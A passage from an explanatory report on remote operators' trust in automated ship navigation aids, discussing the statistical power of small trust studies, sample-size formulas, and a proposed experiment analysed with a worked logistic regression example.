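The experiment was meant to have 34 participants, but the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted recruitment. The sample size calculation assumed that the two groups' trust would differ by a full standard deviation. With eleven people in each group, the experiment would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five. So it does not show that operators fail to notice the difference between 70 and 90 per cent accuracy. On one question, operators with the more accurate aid were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain.

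Wilson and colleagues found that the aid's accuracy had the largest effect on trust among the most tired operators, who came to the simulator after working more than 12 hours that day. This could matter for night watches ashore, but they divided 22 people into six groups, an average of fewer than four in each.

Correlations between ratings and behaviour need even larger samples. With n people and one pair of measurements from each, a correlation reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05 if it is larger than

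t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the critical value from a standard statistical table, 2.57 for seven people and 2.06 for 26. The last column of the table below gives the approximate chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, twice the average in Patton's review.

| Number of people | Study of that size | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
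| 7 | Madsen and colleagues | 0.75 | 10% |
| 17 | Ranes and colleagues | 0.48 | 20% |
| 26 | Song and colleagues | 0.39 | 30% |
| 85 | none of the ship experiments | 0.21 | 80% |

If the true correlation between trust ratings and correct interventions were 0.3, a study of seven people would fail to detect it nine times in ten. Any significant correlation it did find would be at least 0.75, more than twice the true value. Small studies can therefore wrongly suggest that ratings don't matter or exaggerate how much they do.

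The number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation r is approximately

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A study needs 85 operators to detect a correlation of 0.3 between trust ratings and correct interventions, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. To detect a correlation of 0.15, it needs about 347, which is probably more qualified remote operators than any laboratory could recruit.

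Repeated measurements from each person help. Ranes and colleagues had four trials per aviator and used mixed models, as Song and colleagues did. But 17 people are still too few to rule out a modest relationship between trust and use.

### A test for ship supervision

A better experiment would ask remote operators about each plan and then record what they do with it. They would sit at a shore console with several ships to watch, and each encounter would go as follows:

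1. An alert appears, and the display shows the traffic and the planned manoeuvre. Independent experts have already judged whether the plan needs an intervention, and about one in four does.
2. The operator rates from 0 to 100 how much they trust the system to handle this encounter and how confident they would be of handling it themselves.
3. The operator approves the plan, lets it run or takes control.
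4. The computer records the decision and compares the ship's track after any takeover with the original plan.

Since the question about trust could itself put operators on guard, a comparison group should do the same encounters without rating anything.

The researchers could then analyse the decisions with logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is here the probability that the operator intervenes. This avoids impossible predictions below 0 or above 100 per cent. The model is

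log-odds of intervening = b₀ + b₁ × T + b₂ × N + b₃ × T × N + personal offset

T is the operator's trust rating minus their average rating, divided by 10. N is 1 if the plan needs an intervention and 0 if not. The personal offset accounts for some operators being more inclined to step in than others.

Suppose the results were b₀ = −1.5, b₁ = −0.5, b₂ = 2.0 and b₃ = 0.3. An operator with a personal offset of 0 rates a plan 20 points above their own average, so T = 2. The plan is actually poor, so N = 1. The prediction builds up step by step:

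| Term | What the coefficient describes | Contribution | Running total | Probability of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | readiness to interrupt a good plan at average trust | −1.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| b₁ × T | effect of each extra 10 points of trust when the plan is good | −1.0 | −2.5 | 8% |
| b₂ × N | effect of the plan being poor, at average trust | +2.0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| b₃ × T × N | how far the effect of trust differs when the plan is poor | +0.6 | 0.1 | 52% |

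The operator has about an even chance of catching this poor plan, compared with 62 per cent at average trust (a log-odds of −1.5 + 2.0 = 0.5). The extra 20 points of trust therefore reduce the chance of an unneeded intervention from 18 to 8 per cent, but also reduce the chance of a needed one from 62 to 52 per cent.

A negative b₁ would show that operators with higher trust interrupt good plans less often, and b₃ shows whether the same holds for poor plans. If b₁ were −0.5 and b₃ were 0.5, the two would cancel, and operators would catch poor plans equally often whatever their trust rating. If b₃ were 0, the chance of catching this plan would be only 38 per cent. A negative b₃ would be worse, because high trust would then reduce needed interventions more strongly than unneeded ones.

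The regression alone can't show whether the ratings identify the right plans. If operators rated every poor plan low and acted on their ratings, the ratings would predict correct interventions almost perfectly, but b₂ and b₃ could both be close to zero. This is because b₂ measures only what operators notice beyond what their ratings reflect.

The researchers should also compare the ratings of good and poor plans directly. A simple measure is how often a randomly chosen good plan gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen poor one. This would be 50 per cent if the ratings were unrelated to quality. In the earlier invented comparison of displays, it would be about 64 per cent for the existing display and for A, and 92 per cent for B. Ratings predict correct interventions if they are lower for poor plans and operators act on them.

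If the coefficients are like those above and ratings scatter by about 20 points, a study would need roughly 700 decisions, such as 35 operators with 20 plans each, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting b₃. It would need more if trust affected some operators' decisions much more than others'. Testing whether more trusting operators make better decisions than their colleagues would still take about 85 operators for a correlation of 0.3. Giving each operator more plans would help only a little, because the comparison is between people.

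The same data could show whether trust ratings are worth collecting. The researchers could add self-confidence and the number of ships under supervision to the model, then check whether trust ratings still improve its predictions for operators whose data were not used to fit it. If they do not, a remote operation centre would learn more from recording which plans its operators override and having experts review a sample of plans, including some that nobody overrode.
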